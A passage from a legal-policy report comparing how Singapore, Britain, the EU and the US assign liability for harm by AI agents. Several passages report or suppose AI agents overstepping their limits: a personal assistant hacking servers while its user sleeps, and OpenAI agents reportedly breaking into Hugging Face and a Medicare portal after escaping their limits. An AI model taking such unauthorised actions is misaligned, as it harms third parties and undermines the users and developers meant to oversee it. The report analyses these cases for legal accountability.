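The second doctrine could also help the victims of Alice's agent. A court could reason that a properly built personal assistant does not hack servers, and leave Y to show that it took care. Y has the test results and records, so it can show whether it took care far more easily than the victims can. But if no explanation ever satisfied the court, Y would in effect be liable without fault.

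### Singapore's guidance for companies

IMDA's separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI could give courts some idea of what reasonable care involves. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 organisations. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit the risks before using an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to use it responsibly.

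For an agent like Alice's, the first step would mean that Y decides which sites and files the agent can reach. A deploying business would do the same for its own systems and name the people who approve important actions. Both owe users information. According to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI guidance governance data protection and legal responsibility*, organisations should tell users the range of actions the agent can take, what data it can access and how to raise a problem. Staff who use agents in their work should also learn how agents commonly fail. Users are then responsible for working within what they have been told.

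The framework gives victims no right to compensation, but a claimant could use it as evidence that a careful company would have limited the agent's access. Guidance like this could start to provide the baseline for care that Cheong and colleagues found missing.

### How Britain names someone in advance

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* resulted from a review by the Law Commissions, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They consulted from 2018 to 2020 and made 75 recommendations in 2022. Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally without anybody watching the road. The authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the vehicle can do this. A vehicle might qualify on motorways in dry weather, for instance, but not in a city centre.

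Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, an organisation responsible for how the vehicle drives. This may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, as Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains. The entity must be reputable, competent and financially sound. The financial requirement solves the problem in the first section's bonus example, where a fine worked only if the agent had 10 to lose. The government must also enter the entity's name in a public register before the authorisation takes effect, so a victim would not have to work out which company in a long supply chain to look for.

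The user-in-charge is a person who sits in the vehicle and could take the controls but is not driving. She must be awake and fit to drive, but does not have to watch the road. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives her immunity from criminal offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives itself. She loses this immunity if she deliberately interferes with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. In court, she has to prove she was the user-in-charge at the time.

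The vehicle may ask her to take over, and must give her enough time to do so. If she does not respond by the deadline, she can become liable for what happens next. But the Act also requires the vehicle to deal safely with her failure to respond, and she keeps her immunity if an offence results from its failure to do that. Alice's agent had no rule requiring it to make the situation safe when she was unresponsive, and it went ahead because she was asleep.

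Some vehicles will travel with only passengers or freight, or empty. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys, in addition to the self-driving entity. The operator must detect and respond to problems, and the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* compare its role to that of a bus operator.

| What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The vehicle runs a red light while driving itself | The self-driving entity, through fines or loss of the authorisation |
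| The user ignores a request to take over and the vehicle then speeds | The user, unless the vehicle failed to handle her silence safely |
| An empty vehicle breaks down on a motorway | The licensed operator |
| A child has no seat belt on, or nobody pays a toll | The user |
| The vehicle injures a pedestrian while driving itself | The insurer pays the compensation |

The last row comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* says the 2018 Act confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of automated vehicle accidents. An insurer that has paid can then claim against anyone else who was liable, such as a manufacturer. The 2024 Act adds redress notices, which let the government make a self-driving entity or operator that has broken the rules put things right if road users have suffered. CMS's *Automated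 Vehicles Act 2024* notes that redress notices can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

The 2024 Act gives immunity to the person in the vehicle and places duties on the self-driving entity that it would not otherwise have. The entity also commits a crime if it misleads the government or withholds information in ways that affect safety. It is therefore misleading for Gabison and Xian to cite the two British Acts as examples of governments shielding AI providers from liability. Independent inspectors investigate accidents without assigning blame, so that engineers can learn from them, and a regulator decides separately whether to punish anyone.

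Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but at the end of May 2026 the official text still marked the whole scheme for authorising vehicles as prospective. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. On 17 June, Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) announced a consultation on a draft, and the consultation closed on 9 September. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of 2027. A pilot programme began in May 2026, according to Future Transport-News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*, but in late 2026 it is still too early to know how well the permanent scheme will work.

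### Speed, cost and the incentive to test

Singapore's courts could already hear a negligence claim about an AI agent without a new statute. Britain will have taken about nine years, from the first consultation to the expected start of the scheme, to assign responsibility for self-driving vehicles alone. Once the scheme is running, though, it should be much faster for victims. An injured pedestrian claims from an insurer, which then argues with the manufacturer about the software. In a negligence claim, someone who lost $3,000 because of Alice's agent would have to argue with several companies themselves, and would be unlikely to pay experts to examine how a model was trained.

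IMDA's group suggested ways to make fault-based claims cheaper, including quicker tribunals for consumers, duties to keep records and legal presumptions in the claimant's favour. It also considered strict liability for several companies in the supply chain. One of them, chosen for its resources or closeness to the victim, could pay first and recover shares from the others, a role similar to that of Britain's insurers.

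Some members objected that strict liability treats a developer who tested its agent the same as one who did not. The GovTech technology chief makes the same argument in The Business Times and concludes that the incentive to test would disappear. But a careful developer has fewer accidents to pay for. If an untested agent causes ten leaks a year, each costing outsiders $100,000, and testing costs $200,000 a year and cuts the number to four, then under strict liability testing saves the developer $400,000 a year.

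| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only if victims prove fault, which they manage for one leak in ten | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Pays for every leak | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

Under the fault-based rule, the developer saves money by not testing, even though a court would always excuse a developer that had tested. Under strict liability, it saves $400,000 by testing. The objection is correct only if a developer's costs don't depend on its accidents, for example because an insurer charges every developer the same premium. The fault-based rule would also work well if victims could usually prove fault, so the choice between the rules depends largely on how hard that is.

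Other objections to strict liability are stronger. Users who never pay may become careless about the tasks and permissions they give an agent. A leak can also spread so widely that a small company could not pay for the damage or insure against it. The group discussed capping liability, or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products.

### Agents without a route

The British scheme relies on knowing what a vehicle is for. Driving has rules, and the Act compares automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. An official can list the roads on which a vehicle meets that standard. A general-purpose agent will be given tasks that nobody can list in advance, and no single kind of human worker could serve as the standard for booking classes, writing software and researching health statistics.

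But naming a responsible party does not require such a list. A legislature could require every company that sells an AI agent to the public to register someone who will answer for the agent, show that it can pay, and carry insurance. No one would have to certify what the agent can do safely. The legislature could also copy the British offence of marketing a vehicle as self-driving without authorisation. Then Y could not sell its agent as able to work unattended while its terms made Alice responsible for everything the agent did.

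Agents with a narrower job could go through the whole process. A housing office could seek authorisation for an agent that gathers documents and drafts decisions on one benefit, using named databases and sending nothing without approval. The authorisation would name the developer as responsible for how the agent performs within those limits, and the office as responsible for supervising the agent and keeping it within them. If the office later let the agent stop payments by itself, that use would fall outside the authorisation, and the decision to allow it would clearly be the office's.

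A register helps only if victims can find out whose agent harmed them. Vehicles carry number plates, but Hugging Face shut out its intruders without knowing that they were OpenAI's. Some agents would also have no company behind them, because anyone can assemble one from free software such as OpenClaw. British motor insurers jointly fund a bureau that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A scheme for AI agents would need a similar fund, and registered companies would probably have to pay for it.

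## European Union law on providers, deployers and defective software

Britain's scheme covers one kind of machine, but the European Union has two general laws that apply to AI agents along with other software. Under the AI Act of 2024, regulators enforce separate duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. The Product Liability Directive of the same year lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, and software now clearly counts as a product. If a benefits agency's AI agent wrongly stops a family's payments, the AI Act gives the family no right to compensation, and the Directive covers only a small part of their likely losses.

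### When sorting claims is high-risk

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose. The Act's list of high-risk purposes, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and deciding to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The Act includes these uses because, according to *Recital 58* on the same site, claimants usually depend on the benefits and are in a weak position relative to the authority that pays them.

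The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information service on the Act, explains in *Essential Services* that systems are high-risk if they determine whether an authority should grant, deny or reclaim a benefit. The Service Desk does not consider a system high-risk if it only works out which official should assess an application, because such a system does not evaluate the claimant.

An agent that "sorts claims" could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on what the sorting does. It is not high-risk if it sends each file to the right desk, but it is high-risk if it lists a family as no longer qualifying and their payments stop.

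### What the vendor and the agency each owe

Suppose a company sells the agency an AI agent for deciding housing benefit claims. Under the Act, that company is the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The agency is the deployer. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended articles, which divide the duties for this agent roughly as follows.

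| Stage | Vendor | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Check the agent against the Act's requirements, document it and register it | Assess the risks to claimants' rights, register as a user, and refuse any agent the vendor has not registered |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can override and stop it | Choose officials with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
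| During use | Correct faults and keep the logs it controls | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants about the agent |
| When a serious risk appears | Correct, disable or withdraw the agent and inform the authorities | Suspend the agent, and inform the vendor and the regulator |

This follows what each party can control, since the agency cannot change how the vendor built the agent and the vendor cannot see how busy the agency's officials are. For a benefits system, though, the vendor does the pre-sale check itself, so the agency has to rely on the vendor's judgement unless it also tests the agent.

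Article 14 of the Act requires the vendor to enable the official overseeing the agent to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, interrupt it, and stay aware of the human tendency to trust computers too much. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties, which include giving its overseers the "necessary support". An agency that leaves an official less than two and a half minutes per claim would struggle to show that it had done so, but the Act sets no minimum time.

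Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* says the assessment must describe how and how often the public body will use the agent, which groups the agent may affect, what harm it could do them, and who will oversee it. The assessment must also set out what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the regulator, but does not need its approval. This improves on New York's disclosure law, which required much less, but a thorough assessment does not ensure that the body supervises the agent well.

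### How an agency becomes a provider

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems, so an agency that buys an ordinary office assistant and tells it to decide housing claims becomes a provider. The agency would have to check and document an agent whose model it did not train and may be unable to inspect.

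The original developer then stops being the provider of that system but must help the agency. Since a 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. The developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which it could do in one sentence of the product's documentation.

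The agency would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them, so it would be sensible not to use the assistant for claims. This protects families only if administrators know the rule. An official who asks the assistant which of 200 families no longer qualify may not realise that she has changed its purpose.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

These duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list, such as those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

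The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements made compliance harder than legislators had expected. It also weakens a duty that matters for administrators. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take measures to support this. Deployers may now process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to find out whether a system is biased, so the benefits agency could test whether its agent stops payments more often for one ethnic group.

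Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by the starting date unless their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public agency that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. If the vendor replaces the underlying model before then, a regulator might treat this as a significant change and end the exemption.

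### Liability without fault for software

The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, which the AI Act does not. Since 1985, European manufacturers have been liable for defective products even if they were careful, but it was unclear how far this applied to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and counts AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free software that people develop outside a business, but a company that builds such software into an agent and sells the agent is liable for defects in the software.

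The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias had argued that a learning machine's mistakes are not defects, but under the Directive they can be. The executive in his example, who missed a meeting because of the elevator, would still get no compensation, since he lost only money.

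A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence is not available for software the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. If the vendor changes the agent's model after the sale and the agent starts to misread payslips, the vendor cannot escape liability by showing that the agent worked well when the agency bought it. This rule suits AI agents, because the developer makes their dispositions (assumption 3) and can keep changing them.

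The European Parliament and Council also restricted other ways for companies to avoid liability. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and listing every possible fault in a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer is no less liable because an outsider exploited a weakness in the product, so the vendor of a defective agent could not reduce its liability by blaming a stranger whose email misled the agent. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them.

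A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court presumes that the product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. In complex cases, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions.

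These rules would remove much of the difficulty for the victims in Singapore's hypothetical case, who would no longer need to show what a reasonable developer does. However, a manufacturer keeps one important defence. It is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Its own ignorance is not enough, so this defence gets weaker as incidents become public, as does a claim that a harm was unforeseeable.

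The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Member states may not make the rules stricter or weaker overall, but they may remove the defence about undiscoverable defects for particular kinds of product. National law decides how to calculate compensation. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private vendor. She would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state.

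### What the family could recover

Suppose the agent misreads a letter about a temporary job and stops a family's housing benefit of €900 a month. An official approves the decision along with many others that day. The family wins an appeal after three months. By then it has paid bank charges and penalties for late rent, and the mother has lost wages and needed treatment for depression. The agent has also deleted documents the family uploaded.

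| Loss | Amount | From the vendor under the Directive | From the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' benefit | €2,700 | No | Yes, through the appeal |
| Bank charges and rent penalties | €240 | No | Depends on national law and data protection law |
| Treatment and lost wages | €2,100 | Possibly | Depends on national law and data protection law |
| Replacing the documents | €60 | Doubtful | Depends on national law and data protection law |

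The Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from one of these kinds of damage, so it does not cover the benefit or the charges. It also excludes privacy breaches and discrimination as grounds for a claim. The people whose documents leaked in the Singapore case would have no claim under it either, because a leak does not count as destruction or corruption.

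Medically certified psychological harm counts as injury, so the mother has a possible claim. But whether a product is defective depends on its safety, not its fitness for use, so the vendor could argue that an agent that reads letters badly is a poor product but not a dangerous one. She would also have to show that the agent's error caused her illness. A breach of the AI Act's requirements might support a presumption in her favour, but only once those requirements apply.

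The documents are a doubtful case because the Directive excludes data that people use even partly for professional purposes. The family's copies were private, but the agency's officials used the uploaded ones in their work.

The vendor therefore has little reason to fear the Directive. If its agent wrongly stopped payments to 100 families a year, and each lost €2,940 in benefit and charges, the families would lose €294,000. If two people also became ill, at a cost of €2,100 each, the vendor would owe at most €4,200 under the Directive, or about 1.4% of the total loss. The agency could use its contract to make the vendor bear more of the cost, but it has little incentive to. When it repays a family's benefit, it pays only what it already owed, and it saves money whenever a family doesn't appeal.

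The agency itself could become liable under the Directive if it substantially modified the agent without the vendor's consent and put it into use. Courts would have to decide whether running a benefits office counts as a commercial activity. The Directive treats products made for publicly funded services as commercial, which suggests that running the office may count too.

### Claims against the agency

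The appeal is the family's strongest remedy because the family only has to show that it was entitled to the benefit, whoever made the mistake. For the charges and the illness, the family can sue the agency under national rules on the liability of public bodies, which the Directive leaves intact. These rules differ between countries and often require proof of fault. An agency that ignored earlier complaints or failed to train its overseers would find it hard to deny fault.

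A person can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the regulation was breached, but a wrong decision is not automatically a breach. The family might establish one by showing that the agency used inaccurate data about the job. The family would also have to prove its loss, although CMS reports that the EU's Court of Justice interprets damage broadly and does not require a noticeable disadvantage. Awards for distress can be small. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 17 Sep* (2025) describes a Danish woman who appealed for more after winning about €335 from a municipality that had shared her health information by mistake.

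The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an official's hurried signature on a machine's recommendation might not make the agency's decision a human one.

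Once the high-risk rules apply, the family will also be able to demand an explanation of the agent's role in the decision and complain to the regulator. These rights provide accountability but not compensation. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine public bodies, so an agency that breaks the rules may face no fine.

### The liability proposal the Commission dropped

The Commission had also planned to make fault-based claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have let courts order companies and other users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The proposal covered deployers as well as developers, and any kind of loss that national law recognised. A family could have used it to recover bank charges in countries that compensate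 such losses.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the laws of the 27 member states. Under the withdrawn rules, the family would normally still have had to show that somebody was careless, so compensation would not have been guaranteed. The rules would have helped most with losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

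### Purposes that nobody fixed in advance

The AI Act's categories depend on someone deciding what a system is for before it is used. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program for screening job applications has such a purpose, but a company can sell an AI agent to do whatever its customers ask. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, note that Singapore has a framework written specifically for such agents, while the European Union has none. The AI Act applies to AI agents as it does to other AI systems, so the lack of a specific framework does not by itself show a gap.

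Article 25 is the best reply to the objection. Legislators foresaw that people would give general-purpose systems new tasks, so they placed the provider's duties on whoever gives such a system a high-risk purpose. This rule works if an administrator decides to use an office assistant for benefit claims.

Article 25's rule on changing an AI system's purpose works less well if the agent itself takes on the new task. Suppose an official at a benefits agency tells an agent to remove duplicate records. The agent concludes that a family has claimed twice and suspends one of the payments. Neither the vendor nor the agency intended the agent to decide who receives benefits, so it is unclear whether anyone changed its purpose. A regulator could argue that the agency changed it by giving the agent access to the payment system, but Article 25 does not mention access.

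Some dangerous conduct also has nothing to do with a listed purpose. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching public spending, a purpose that would not have made it high-risk. The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, addresses such cases by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever the models are used for. This answers part of the objection, but the chapter places no duty on the benefits agency and does not require anyone to check what an agent can do inside a particular office.

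The Product Liability Directive depends less on a fixed purpose than the AI Act does, because courts consider any reasonably foreseeable use and what a product may learn later. The AI Act would work better for agents if it classified them by their permissions as well as their purposes, so that an agent able to stop a payment was high-risk whatever its assigned task. An agency can already adopt that rule itself. It can let the agent that removes duplicates read payment records but not change them, and apply all the high-risk duties before it grants further permissions.

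## United States law, bills and contracts on harm by AI agents

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Anyone an agent harms has to rely on state law, general doctrines such as negligence, and a 1986 federal hacking statute. California has barred one defense that companies might have used, and several members of Congress want to go further. At least one large AI provider has rewritten its contracts to make its business customers responsible for its AI's mistakes.

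### The excuse that California removed

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added one section, 1714.46, to the Civil Code. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. The word "used" extends the rule to deployers, and apparently even to an individual like Alice in the Singapore example.

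Victims must still prove whatever negligence or product liability law requires, because the provision does not give them a new claim. Defendants may still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was partly at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain (California Legislature, 2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

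A company can't defend itself by saying that its agent decided on its own to hack a server, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the hack. Much the same facts could support either defence. The victim can answer the second with the company's test results and earlier incidents, though, so the agent's autonomy doesn't end the case.

The statute also affects how a jury divides fault. Suppose a leak costs someone $10,000 and causes distress worth $5,000, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the deployer. In a California negligence case, each can owe the whole financial loss, but only its own share of the damages for distress. If the developer is bankrupt, the deployer owes $11,500 and the victim can't recover the remaining $3,500. Because the agent is neither a person nor an entity, the jury has no reason to give it a percentage. In Tibebu and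 Shemtaga's model, by contrast, software could hold much of the responsibility.

### Whose act it was

California now forbids excuses like Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Canadian tribunal that rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has no authority over American courts, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) expects those courts to reach the same result. *Moffatt* was simple because the airline ran the chatbot and the customer dealt only with the airline. Two American cases also involve a vendor.

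In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, alleging that the software discriminated against him. Workday was not the employer, but American laws against employment discrimination also cover an employer's agents. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in California let the applicant proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employer's agent. The court has not found that Workday discriminated.

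The legal agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can consent to act for an employer and can pay damages, so the theory avoids the Restatement's objection that software cannot be an agent. It could make a vendor liable to people who never dealt with the vendor, if the vendor's product does work the employer would otherwise do. But the theory depends on statutes that mention agents, so it would not automatically help a family whose housing payments stop or a stranger whose server an AI agent damages.

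*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned Comet, a Perplexity browser whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that Perplexity had ignored repeated demands to stop and was putting customers' data at risk. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon's site while the case continued, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

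On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order. The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that the statute "contemplates access by a person". It treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and the customer as the person who used it to access Amazon's computers.

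The court relied partly on how the software worked. Perplexity's servers received pictures of the customer's screen and sent instructions to the customer's browser, but never connected to Amazon directly. At the June hearing, Stockopedia reports, one of the judges had suggested a different view, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. An agent that connects to a website from its developer's own servers would fit that description better. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to the hacking statute by having the agent connect from the customer's device, even if the developer controls the agent just as closely.

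The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, thinks the ruling is right both legally and technically because users operate the tool. That argument is persuasive for a customer who wants help with her own shopping. But the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws, and Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) notes that Amazon can still pursue other claims, such as breach of its website's terms. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

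### When nobody intended the break-in

Perplexity's customers wanted the assistant to enter Amazon's site. An agent that breaks into a server unasked raises a different problem, because a plaintiff under the federal statute must show that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. The other elements include a lack of authorisation and at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

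Suppose Alice's agent had hacked the cloud company's servers in California. The agent can't be the defendant, because the statute covers only persons. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Alice might be the person who accessed the servers, because she was using the tool. But she was asleep, and she had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. The company that built the agent didn't know about the hack either. The act may legally be Alice's, but nobody had the intent the statute requires.

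| What happens | Who probably accessed the server | Whether that person intended to |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to break into a rival's server | The user | Yes |
| A user asks for a class booking and the agent breaks in | The user, or the developer if the agent runs on its servers | No |
| A developer runs a test and its agents break into another company | The developer | Probably not, unless its staff knew and let the agents continue |

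If a human employee had broken in to finish a task, the employee would have had the intent, and a prosecutor could have charged him regardless of what his employer knew. With an AI agent, there is no such employee to charge. One of the Ninth Circuit judges asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Some scholars would let courts attribute intent to software without treating it as a person, but the statute does not provide for that.

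If a company's staff know that its agents are inside someone else's system and leave them running, it is much easier to argue that the company intends the access. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal are harder cases, because the company had warnings that agents were escaping their limits but says it linked its agents to these break-ins only afterwards.

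Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits that OpenAI faces over its agents or products. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. It argues that OpenAI cannot escape liability by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI points to the technical report it published, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model. Section 1714.46 may prevent OpenAI from using its AI's autonomy as a defence, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the company acted knowingly, which computer-crime laws generally require.

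Florida's attorney general has avoided much of this difficulty by relying on consumer protection law. He is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable and from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. People at the company make its safety claims, so a court can judge whether those claims are misleading without asking what an agent intended.

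### Whether existing law is enough

Many lawyers think the general law already covers most harm by AI agents. Neither negligence nor product liability requires intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go forward. The law firm Dickinson Wright finds that courts consistently hold whoever uses a tool responsible for what it does. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, similarly told congressional staff at a panel that lawyers will go after the company rather than the model, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*.

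On this view, the failure of the hacking statute matters less than it seems, because Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without showing that OpenAI meant to break in. Courts can also adjust the standard of care as they learn about agents, whereas a rule that Congress writes for the agents of 2026 might not suit later ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, disagrees. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) calls proving negligence or a defect an "impossible burden", because the developers hold the evidence about design and training. That is an exaggeration, since American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal documents. But a victim must first present a plausible case, and experts can cost more than a small claim is worth.

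American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for careless conduct that causes only financial loss. If an agent damages a company's server, the company has a better chance of recovering damages than a shopkeeper who loses a day's sales because the company's service is down. The Institute for Law & AI warns that existing law may let a developer escape liability when a criminal misuses its model, because a court may treat the deliberate crime as the real cause of the harm.

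Keith's panel identified further hard cases, including open models that several people have modified and harmful acts that nobody intended. Existing law looks adequate for a case like Air Canada's, where the customer knows whom to sue and can easily prove the mistake. It is least adequate for strangers with small or purely financial losses, and for disasters that would cost more than the responsible company owns.

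### The proposals in Congress

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply the federal hacking statute to operators and developers of AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

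The liability could be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences.

This would close most of the gap over intent, because prosecutors would no longer need a person who meant to break in. An operator knows that it is running an agent even when it doesn't know what the agent is doing. But recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so if the test is whether the agent was reckless, a court would again have to decide what state of mind software can have. Hawley's own account avoids this problem by applying the test to users. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

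The developer's test would be demanding in cases like those of June and July. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could, and the dispute would be about its safeguards. A case like the Medicare break-in would also become easier to bring, because it would depend on what the developer knew about the agent's abilities, not on whether it expected a hack during research on health spending.

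It would still be unsettled which safeguards count as reasonable. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A court could therefore expect limits on access, automatic monitoring and somebody with authority to stop the agents, but not a person reading every step.

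Opponents of the bill think it holds the wrong party liable. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers drove off in its car, and raises the concern that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China. The comparison works when a criminal uses an AI system for his own purposes, but not when an agent breaks in without being told to. In that case no person intended the crime, so if only those who intend a crime had to pay, the victim would bear the loss.

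A better objection is that the standard for developers seems low for a crime. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, and most serious crimes require more than carelessness. A volunteer who contributes to free agent software might have reason to know that it could hack, but have no control over how people use it. Congress could answer this objection by keeping the lower standard for compensation and requiring actual knowledge or recklessness for prison.

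Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill aims to clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes it as a way for victims to claim damages. The draft thus addresses third parties, whom principal-agent theory leaves out. How much it would help them depends on whether they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

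Other proposals set out a wider range of standards:

| Proposal | Who could be liable | What a victim would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or misuse a system | A defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product | Bill from 2025, not passed |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Negligence, breach of warranty, or grounds for strict liability | Draft released in March 2026 |
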